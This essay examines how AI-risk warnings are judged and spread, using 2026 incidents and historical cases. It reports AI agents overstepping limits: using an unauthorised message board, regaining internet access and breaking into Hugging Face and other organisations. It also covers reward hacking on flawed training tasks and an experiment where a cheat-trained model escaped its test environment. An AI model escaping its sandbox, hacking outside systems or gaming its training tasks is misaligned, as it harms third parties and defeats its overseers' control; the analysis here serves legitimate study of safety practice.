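In its full technical report, published on 26 August, OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, emphasizes this difference, because saying "should" means admitting a mistake rather than describing a missed opportunity.

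The people who decided on 27 June not to stop the test knew that agents were using an unauthorised message board to move through OpenAI's network. That was reason enough to stop until somebody understood what was happening, even if the agents had never reached Hugging Face. Judging these people by the breach would be outcome bias, because they did not know what would happen two weeks later.

Whether this was normalization of deviance depends on why the staff let the test continue. In a test of hacking skill, the models are supposed to attack things, so a real attack may look like part of the exercise. Models also cheat on tests so often that staff may have seen this as one more case of cheating. Either explanation would resemble what happened at NASA, where faults were so common that no single fault stood out. But the on-call staff may instead have misjudged something they had never seen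 before, which would not be normalization.

The decision to resume testing in July follows Vaughan's pattern more closely. The security team found a fault, repaired what it could see and carried on before anyone had understood the significance of the message board and the internet access. Agents regained internet access on 8 July, the day the rebuild was completed. The team that had seen the warning in May and the leaders who responded in July also knew different parts of what had happened. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that an organization's structure keeps people from seeing how serious a problem is, even though nobody is hiding it.

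The events at OpenAI differ from NASA's acceptance of damaged O-rings, which continued for years and went through formal reviews. The OpenAI events took about seven weeks, and the company has not described any review that judged the message board acceptable. A breakdown in communication would explain much of what happened. OpenAI also commissioned an outside investigation from the research organizations METR and Redwood Research, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that it asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period includes the breach but not the decisions in May and June.

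The evidence of normalization is clearer at Anthropic. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's system for flagging flawed training tasks, including ones that rewarded models for cheating. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing tasks faster than it could check them. Staff had to review each flag and dismissed some correct ones as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Like NASA, Anthropic had a working warning system and a schedule that made it tempting to explain the warnings away. But it began to address the problem before any of that summer's incidents became public. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of them, and fixed those before putting them back into use.

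### The response to the breach

After the July incident, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible. If AI companies had come to see such incidents as routine, they would again have repaired the damage and carried on. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the two-week training pause was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development because of safety concerns. But the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and Astra's hacking ability, which also delayed that model's release, gave it another reason for caution.

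OpenAI also now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. Staff therefore have to show that the alert is mistaken to keep the activity going, whereas NASA's engineers had to show that flying was unsafe to stop it. The rule will work only if responders don't get used to calling alerts false, as some of Anthropic's reviewers did.

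Other companies checked their own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs, which the company began two days after OpenAI's announcement. It stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations since April. None of the three had alerted Anthropic, and the two it reached had not noticed. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that Meta also disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system.

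These disclosures are evidence against the idea that incidents are being treated as routine, but they also show that the public record of incidents had been misleadingly incomplete. Until late July, an observer could have said that no company's models were known to have done this, although models from at least two companies already had.

Anthropic's explanation of its incidents became less reassuring over time, the opposite of what Vaughan found at NASA. In July the company said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models they had no internet access when they did. By the end of August, it also blamed the models' tendency to explain away evidence that their targets were real and their willingness to do harm to finish a task.

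Officials also responded. On 4 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena later that month, and Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September.

None of this shows that the caution will last. After Challenger, NASA stopped flying shuttles for more than two and a half years, a stronger response than anything AI companies did in 2026, but it still gradually returned to the same habits. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause as a possible guide for handling safety concerns. It adds that nothing guarantees OpenAI or Anthropic will give themselves enough time in future, and that several OpenAI safety leaders had recently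 left.

### Whether warning shots change behaviour

OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", which is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could prompt people to act. Some people who think AI danger is real but underrated expect such an event to make everyone take the danger seriously. Others think it will have little effect.

*Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the pessimistic case. It accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that AI much more capable than people would kill everyone. In their view, people have already met many warning signs with "a collective shrug". They expect each AI escape attempt to be only slightly more competent than the last, and so not to make news, until one succeeds. As in Bostrom's treacherous turn, an AI capable of killing everyone would give no warning, so any warning has to come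 from a weaker system. If that system caused a disaster, people could blame its weakness or whoever misused it, and conclude that they need more capable AI.

They also doubt that AI companies could learn from a disaster, arguing that the companies cannot trace a failure to its cause and only train the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. By contrast, when fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to find the probable cause and change the design, and later crews reached the moon.

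The summer of 2026 did not go quite as this argument predicts. Companies paused work they wanted to do, at considerable cost, and looked for causes. To test whether flawed training tasks could explain the incidents, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment falls well short of identifying exactly what caused the incidents, and Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause, but it does provide some evidence about why they happened.

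Other reactions were closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares expected. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, by a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, describes readers who dismissed the breach as a marketing stunt, or said it meant little because AI has no intentions of its own or had merely copied hacker stories from its training data. The columnist replies that a company hardly benefits from losing control of its product, and that the victim of a break-in has little reason to care whether the intruder has intentions. The suspicion of marketing does have some basis. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins calls OpenAI's first statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". But a company can exploit a real and serious incident for publicity.

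Dillon and Tinsley's research suggests that people's response to the breach depends heavily on whether they see it as a disaster that almost happened. OpenAI's account gives grounds for seeing it either way. The company warns of a possible loss of control, but it also points out that the breach did not affect its customers' data, and that its models are far less likely to attack other systems when they run with the safeguards it gives released products. That is a good reason to worry less about those products, but not about research models that run without the safeguards, as the ones in July did.

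People who agree that an event was a warning may still disagree about what it was a warning of. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, Americans responded by spending more on science and racing to catch up. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, as If Anyone Builds It notes, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq, which some officials had already wanted to do. Within a week of OpenAI's announcement, Platformer reports, the chipmaker Nvidia and more than 40 other organizations formed an alliance to promote open AI tools for defence. They took the breach as a reason to make powerful AI more widely available. Hugging Face had been unable to defend itself with the leading American models, because their makers had restricted what the models could do in cybersecurity, and it had turned to Chinese models that anyone can download.

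## How failed predictions discredit a warning

A warning can lose its force when a predicted incident doesn't happen. People then have no incident to examine, and they may dismiss the danger along with the prediction.

People are sometimes right to take a warning less seriously after a prediction fails. Whether they are depends on which part of the prediction failed, because most warnings about AI combine claims about when the danger will arrive, how suddenly, in what form, and how bad it will be. Suppose a geologist warns that a volcano will erupt next year and bury the town on its eastern side. If the year passes quietly, the geologist got the date wrong, but the volcano may still erupt. If it erupts that year and the lava runs into the sea, the geologist got the date right but overestimated the danger to the town.

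| What failed | Example | What this counts against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Human-level AI does not arrive in the predicted year | The forecaster's sense of timing | What such an AI would do |
| Speed | AI improves steadily, without a sudden leap | Scenarios in which one AI leaves all others behind | Dangers that build up gradually |
| Form | People fear AI propaganda, but fraud becomes the bigger problem | That route to harm, and precautions against it | Other routes |
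| Severity | AI gains the feared ability and does little harm | The claim that this ability is dangerous | Greater abilities |

Failed predictions count most directly against the danger when AI has the feared ability but does less harm than predicted, because people can then see what the AI does. A missed date usually means that nobody has built the AI in question yet. But missed dates, like quiet years, still count heavily against a forecaster who was nearly certain. Someone who keeps missing in the same direction probably misunderstands how AI develops, and may misunderstand its dangers too.

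### GPT-2

The standard example of a false alarm about AI is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. Trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, it could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications" and release a much smaller one. It called this an experiment. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), an essay arguing for the release of the model, quotes the specific worry that people would use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale".

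Journalists made this sound more dramatic. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* describes a flurry of stories about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". The digital rights group EFF complained that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, studied the risks between releases, and published the full model that November. It had found no strong evidence of misuse, and no flood of propaganda followed.

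OpenAI held GPT-2 back for about nine months because it was unsure about that one model, but it never said that GPT-2 could cause a catastrophe. Its worry about this kind of misuse was reasonable, since criminals now use much stronger language models for fraud, but it overestimated the harm that GPT-2 itself could do. People can be fairly confident of this because OpenAI eventually released the full model. If it hadn't, nobody could have known whether GPT-2 was harmless or whether holding it back had prevented harm.

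The GPT-2 case is good evidence that models as weak as GPT-2 are safe to publish, and that companies sometimes raise an alarm with little to support it. But it is poor evidence of how dangerous a model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra is. OpenAI also had test results to support its concern about Astra, the kind of evidence EFF had asked for in 2019.

### GPT-5 and David Sacks

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many people were disappointed. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* blames a faulty system for choosing which model answered each request, tight usage limits and unpopular changes to the model's personality. OpenAI had also led people to expect each new GPT number to mean a bigger model trained with much more computing power, but GPT-5 was a refinement. Transformer suggests that OpenAI could have avoided the bad headlines by giving the name to o3,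 an earlier model. If so, the name was part of the reason many people decided that AI progress was slowing down.

Two days after the release, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that "The Doomer narratives were wrong" (reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*). He argued that these narratives depended on a rapid take-off, in which the leading AI would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the leading models performed about equally well, kept overtaking each other and were developing different strengths. He thought hard competition among five American companies made it less likely that one company or government would control everything. He also thought predictions of mass unemployment were overhyped, because models still needed people to set their goals and check their work.

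Sacks praised AI's progress and cautioned that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change" and that the market might eventually shrink to a few companies. Tyler Cowen, the economist who had described the "growthers" and "base-raters" of 2020, agreed with Sacks. Cowen was pleased with GPT-5 but thought it counted against the more extreme scenarios, whether destructive or utopian.

Some warnings did involve a rapid take-off. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. The absence of a take-off by August 2025 therefore did not show that the scenario was wrong. Other warnings never depended on a rapid take-off. Karnofsky's story has several competing companies, and a criminal can misuse an AI that never improves itself.

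But some forecasts of very fast progress had failed by then. That month Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonably strong arguments that AI would by now be able to complete, half the time, software tasks that take people eight hours, which it could not. METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, had found that this length historically doubled about every 210 days. Greenblatt estimated that it was doubling every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025, so progress had sped up, but without any very large jumps. Transformer pointed out that GPT-5 was exactly on METR's existing trend. It also reported, in the sceptics' favour, that AI agents often wrote code that worked but that nobody could use without repairs.

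Sacks was right that the leading models were close together, and on Epoch AI's index they still were in November 2026. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* adds that a company that doesn't exist yet could still overtake them all, as Google once did in internet search. But close scores do not show that AI is improving slowly, because the leading models could all be improving quickly at a similar rate. The scores also cover only released models. Competition makes it harder for one company to dominate, but it also makes it harder for any company to slow down, which is why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

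Sacks's point about human control fairly described how most businesses used AI in 2025. A year later, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while working on a task people had set them, though nobody had told them to attack it. An AI can do harm while pursuing a goal people gave it if it chooses its own way of reaching that goal.

Sacks's claims about jobs have held up best. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, countered with a survey showing a 140% jump in layoffs in July 2025, nearly half of them connected to AI and "technological updates". But one month's figures are weak evidence, and the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) says in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had not had a large effect on employment by October 2026.

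The evidence in August 2025 would have supported Sacks in saying that no company was pulling far ahead and that the boldest forecasts for that year had overestimated progress. Those points concern speed and competition, and they do not show that powerful AI would be safe. Even with its caveats, his post was a premature all-clear about the danger as a whole. Within about a week, Transformer warned that policymakers would pick up the story of a slowdown and that preparing for powerful AI would seem less urgent.

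### Sixty years without an intelligence explosion

That November, El Louadi (2025) made a more systematic version of this argument in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. The mathematician I. J. Good had suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". El Louadi found no case of this in sixty years. Attempts at self-improvement had produced modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two, and human researchers had come up with every major advance since 2023. El Louadi concluded that people should become more sceptical of catastrophe in the near future, and that talk of extinction distracts them from surveillance, lost jobs and the concentration of power.

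El Louadi also argued that research was producing smaller and smaller gains. Yearly research spending had risen from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6. But gains on MMLU had to shrink as scores approached 100%, however fast AI was improving. The 60 years, like the 70 quiet years since the Dartmouth meeting, are also weaker evidence than they sound, because for most of them no program could do any AI research.

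In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. At that rate, a year's worth of progress takes about seven months.

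These figures are rough, because Anthropic relied on ratings from its own models and METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Claude also worked under supervision, so this was not the autonomous self-improvement that El Louadi had looked for, and the speed-up might still level off. El Louadi's description of the record was defensible in November 2025, but it was a mistake to infer much about the near future from it, because AI's share of the work grew more than twenty-fold within the following year.

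### How the forecasts turned out

If missed forecasts can discredit people who worry about AI, they should also be able to discredit those who reassure them. Todd compared AI forecasts with about 18 months of results and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated it the most.

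| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
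| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd, who was more optimistic about AI's abilities than most, had given a mathematical result like that only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

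Forecasters underestimated some things, but most correctly expected little effect on the economy as a whole. Todd's own forecast of AI revenue may turn out too high. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

Todd thinks part of the problem was how people read low scores. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a gain of two points and expects another two each time will soon predict scores that are far too low.

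Todd chose which forecasts to score, and several were Todd's own, so the sample is not neutral. None of them were forecasts of harm. They undermine the argument that the danger is remote because AI keeps developing more slowly than people predicted. But the speed of progress in 2025 and 2026 does not show whether powerful AI is safe or dangerous.

### Changing the date

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times, and critics could reasonably suspect it of changing its predictions to avoid being proved wrong. In November 2025 it added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been its authors' most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that their median dates were somewhat later. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, 2027 is the most likely year, but they still think AGI will probably arrive in some other year. Readers could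 easily miss this distinction because of the paper's title.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they could measure had progressed at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. By February, Kokotajlo's median date was late 2029 for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved that date up to mid-2028.

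The dates moved slightly closer again in August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that their earlier method had "huge weaknesses". It relied on METR's task lengths, and nobody knew what task length would show that AI could replace programmers. Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress, then gave even odds that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. In November, all the forecasters in the next update said such an AI would probably arrive in 2027. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic influenced them most. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then.

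The AI Futures Project graded its predictions in public and explained most of its changes, so it is mostly unfair to accuse it of changing its claims to avoid being proved wrong. But dates that move this much in three months are not reliable, and a revision that depends so heavily on one rough estimate might be reversed. Anyone using these forecasts should allow for a wide range of dates, including later ones. Uncertainty this large is also a reason not to be confident that such AI is decades away.

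The newest forecast applies only if there is "no substantial deliberate slowdown". If companies occasionally pause for a few weeks and 2027 ends without the predicted AI, the forecasters could excuse the failure by saying that the prediction never applied. They could prevent this by stating now how long a pause must be to count as substantial.

Other people who warn about AI change their prediction of what form the danger will take instead of when it will come. For example, someone might have said in 2025 that a single AI would become far more capable than all others, and now say that many competing AIs are just as dangerous. The second claim may be right, but it is new and needs its own argument.

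### Whether false alarms make people ignore warnings

The best evidence on whether people stop listening after false alarms comes from weather warnings. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms, allowing for other differences. It estimated that a tornado would kill 12–29% more people and injure 14–32% more where the share was one standard deviation higher.

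Forecasters cannot simply respond by issuing fewer warnings, because they would then miss more tornadoes and give people less time to shelter. Simmons and Sutter found that this harm would be about as large as the benefit of fewer false alarms, so neither more nor less caution would clearly save lives. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found in *False Alarms and Missed Events* that missed tornadoes also reduce trust in forecasters.

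Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether people had ignored the warnings. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people what they had done within a month of a warning. People in counties where a higher share of warnings were false alarms did not clearly think false alarms were more common. But the odds that they had taken some protective action were about 18% lower for every 10 percentage points in that share. It's hard to see how people could react to false alarms they hardly notice, so some other difference between the counties may explain part of the result. Trainor and colleagues urged caution and noted that most earlier research on hazards had found no such effect.

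*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no clear link between a county's false alarms and whether people said they had taken protective action. On average, people estimated that 39% of warnings were false alarms, but the actual share where they lived was about 87%. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. After a false alarm, people mostly felt relief and gratitude, and 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning. What people say they do may differ from what they do, but these results are evidence against the idea that false alarms inevitably make people complacent.

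It can make sense to heed warnings that are usually wrong. If one in four warnings to take shelter is right, sheltering is worthwhile whenever the burden is less than a quarter of the harm it would prevent, and an hour in a basement is a small burden. Precautions against AI can be far more burdensome, and nobody has a record of thousands of AI warnings for working out how many are right. People therefore have to decide whether they trust whoever is giving the warning.

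In this respect, AI warnings resemble some disputed hazard warnings in New Zealand more than they resemble tornado warnings. *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (Eaves, Dyer and Renwick, 2026) describes how hundreds of people in Wellington left their homes because forecasters expected dangerous waves. The damage was limited, and some people called the warning an overreaction. Two months earlier, a mayor had refused to declare an emergency before a cyclone and suggested that the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations. Eaves and colleagues think the problem in such cases is that people distrust institutions, not that they are tired of warnings. They write that false alarms generally don't stop people from responding if they understand the basis for the warning, and they recommend public reviews afterwards. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could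 have explained more of its reasons for withholding GPT-2 in 2019.

### The record of failed doomsdays

Sceptics can also point to a much longer record of warnings that did not come true. The political scientist John Mueller has studied them for decades. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), he discusses the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow, who declared in 1960 that nuclear bombs were certain to go off within ten years if the arms race continued. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. After September 11, 2001, many American officials expected more attacks on that scale, and none came. Experts made many of these predictions, so expertise alone is a weak reason to believe the next one.

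This record should make people distrust confident predictions of disaster, but it is much weaker evidence against cautious ones. If ten unrelated warnings each correctly gave disaster a 5% chance, there would be about a 60% chance that none of the disasters happened. If the correct figure were 90%, at least one disaster would be almost certain. Snow spoke of certainty, but many people who worry about AI give odds closer to 5%.

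Some predictions may also have failed because people acted on them, for instance by agreeing to limit nuclear weapons. Mueller doubts that this explains much, and thinks leaders had little desire for nuclear war anyway. The absence of war fits both explanations, so settling the dispute requires evidence about what those leaders wanted. A fair count of failed predictions should also include failed reassurances, such as those of Cowen's "base-raters" about COVID-19 in early 2020.

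In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the journalist Anderson Cooper on television that humanity might not be here in five years. Gary Marcus makes one of the strongest recent cases against fear of extinction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). Marcus accepts that many people at AI companies sincerely believe what Coxon said, that AI is already doing harm, and that it will presumably become superintelligent eventually. But even a superintelligent AI that wanted to kill everyone would have to find a way to do it, and Marcus has never seen a convincing explanation of how it would. Marcus thinks people who predict extinction underestimate humanity and know very little about war.

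Yudkowsky and Soares usually reply that anyone can predict that a chess program will beat them, even though nobody can predict its moves. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because both sides in chess start with equal pieces. An AI would start without an army or factories, so it matters how it would get them. People might hand them over, as in Karnofsky's story, where AI systems end up managing military strategy. That would give an AI great power, but it wouldn't explain how everyone would die.

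Marcus has a good argument against confident predictions of extinction by 2030. It does much less to rule out smaller catastrophes, and Marcus doesn't claim that it does. Marcus was wrong about AI and mathematics, but that mistake was about how fast AI would improve, so it doesn't refute the argument about how hard it would be to kill everyone. The mistake is, however, a reason to be careful with Marcus's further claim that machines will not try to take over "anytime soon".

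Marcus also argues that ten years of warnings about extinction have made AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors hear that the technology is immensely powerful and put in more money. If this is right, the warnings may have increased the risk of extinction. That would be a reason to change how people warn about AI, but it would not make the warnings false.

Coxon's warning is also hard to check, because "might" is compatible with humanity still being here in five years. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. But ten safe years would barely count against an estimate that low. People who give such warnings would be easier to hold to account if they also predicted what should happen in the years before a catastrophe.

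## How the belief spreads among officials, the media and the public

Most people can't check a warning like Coxon's for themselves, because they have never used an unreleased model and wouldn't know how to read its test results. They rely on what other people seem to believe, how much attention the subject gets, and what politicians they trust say. Any of these can spread a belief much further than the evidence justifies, whether the belief is that AI danger was never serious or that AI is about to kill everyone. Americans heard both claims within a week in September 2026.

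### A week in September 2026

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). The next day, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

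On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face incident, and worried that within 6–12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet. He wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

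Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. The rest of the plan depends on governments and other companies agreeing on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds AI, responded favourably.

President Donald Trump answered on 14 September with six social media posts. He called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax" and himself "the Hoax Buster", according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). Vice President JD Vance told reporters the same day that AI companies' requests for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

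### Information cascades

The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in 1992 how a whole population can reach the wrong conclusion even if everyone reasons well. Suppose AI is dangerous, and people announce one after another whether they think it is. Each has one private piece of evidence, which points the right way two times in three. Each can see what earlier people concluded, but not why. If a person's own evidence and what they infer from earlier conclusions balance exactly, they go with their own evidence.

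The first two people therefore both say what their own evidence suggests. The chance that both wrongly say "safe" is 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine. If they do, and the third person's own evidence points to danger, the first two pieces of evidence outweigh it, and the odds are 2 to 1 that AI is safe. The third person therefore says "safe" whatever their own evidence is, so the fourth learns nothing from hearing it. Everyone who follows is in the same position, so even if a thousand people say "safe", only the first two opinions contain any information. Bikhchandani and colleagues called this an information cascade.

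If the first two people disagree, their evidence cancels out and the third is in the same position as the first. Allowing for this, the group ends up in a wrong cascade one time in five. If 101 people had instead each written down their own evidence and then counted it, the majority would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand.

Cascades are also fragile. A wrong cascade depends on only two pieces of evidence, so a single public finding that points to danger is enough to make people base what they say on their own evidence again. This may help explain why Coxon's resignation had an effect. The science writer Philip Ball points out in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Coxon was a junior researcher and that Bostrom had made similar claims in 2014. But if many people had private doubts and kept quiet because everyone else seemed calm, one conspicuous resignation could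 have prompted them to speak.

A simpler explanation is that the evidence had changed. In the two months before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company and OpenAI had rated a model Critical for the first time. The cascade model applies best where people see only each other's conclusions, but Amodei cited new evidence and gave reasons that other people could examine.

Many of the people who repeated Coxon's warning had no evidence of their own, and a hundred million readers add none by agreeing with it. Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei did have evidence, but they all worked at Anthropic and had probably seen many of the same results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than that of three independent witnesses. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction was "not unreasonable".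 Hinton had left Google in 2023, so his opinion was more independent but less informed about the newest models. Ball complains that journalists hardly questioned any of this because they assumed that the people who make the technology must know best.

Reassurance can spread in the same way. An official who repeated Sacks's dismissal of the "Doomer narratives" without looking at the evidence added no support for it. The risk is greater when one body relies on another's judgement, as NASA's senior managers relied on the judgement of the project engineers. If a regulator accepts a company's safety assessment, and a second government accepts the regulator's, three approvals may depend on one set of tests. Officials can reduce this risk by recording their own judgement before they hear anyone else's and by asking for the evidence behind each approval.

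### The attention cycle

People can also stop worrying about a problem that nobody has solved. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, a 1972 essay about the environment, the economist Anthony Downs described five stages that public attention to many problems goes through. At first only experts and interest groups are alarmed. Then a dramatic event makes the public notice, and people are confident that society can fix the problem quickly. In the third stage they realise what a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from what causes the problem. In the fourth, interest gradually declines as people become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes its place. In the last stage the problem gets only occasional attention, though agencies or laws created while interest was high may survive.

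Public attention can rise and fall in this cycle without the danger shrinking. Downs thought conditions were often worse before the public noticed a problem than afterwards. An official who takes public silence to mean a problem has gone away could therefore declare the danger over at almost any stage.

Worry about AI risk has already risen and fallen at least once. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (January 2026) placed a peak of worry in 2023–2024. He thought that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent, using language that resembled religion or science fiction, and that a backlash was inevitable. By August 2025, Sacks was declaring the doomers wrong. AI models had become far more capable in the meantime, so people did not become less worried because AI had stopped advancing.

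A second turn of Downs's cycle began in September 2026, and the drawbacks of slowing AI development entered the argument almost at once. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that stocks slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay, since slower development could reduce demand for chips and data centres. Trump warned that any slowdown would help China. In Downs's cycle, interest fades next. But the cycle describes a common pattern and sets no timetable, so it gives no basis for predicting that people will have forgotten about AI by a particular date. Downs also thought that problems tend to go through the cycle if they hurt only a minority and don't stay exciting for long, and AI may stay exciting.

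### Cues from party leaders

Many people decide what they think about an unfamiliar issue by finding out where their party stands. The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen tested this in experiments published in 2003. He showed students welfare policies and told some of them which party supported each one. Liberal students supported a harsh policy if they believed Democrats had endorsed it, and conservative students supported a generous one if they believed Republicans had. The party's position mattered much more than the policy's content, but the students thought they had judged the policy on its merits.

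Trump's posts gave Republicans a cue of this kind by comparing fear of AI to the investigation of his links with Russia and to warnings about climate change, both of which he also calls hoaxes. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, says this puts a complex debate into the partisan terms that Trump's movement has used for a decade. Someone who accepts that the other two were hoaxes can now reject warnings about AI without knowing anything about it.

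Trump said there was no danger when he called it a hoax, but he gave no evidence about AI systems to support that claim. His argument about China concerns the disadvantages of slowing down, which could be too great even if the danger is real. He also argued that industry leaders never ask for rules that would ruin them, so something must be wrong with their motives.

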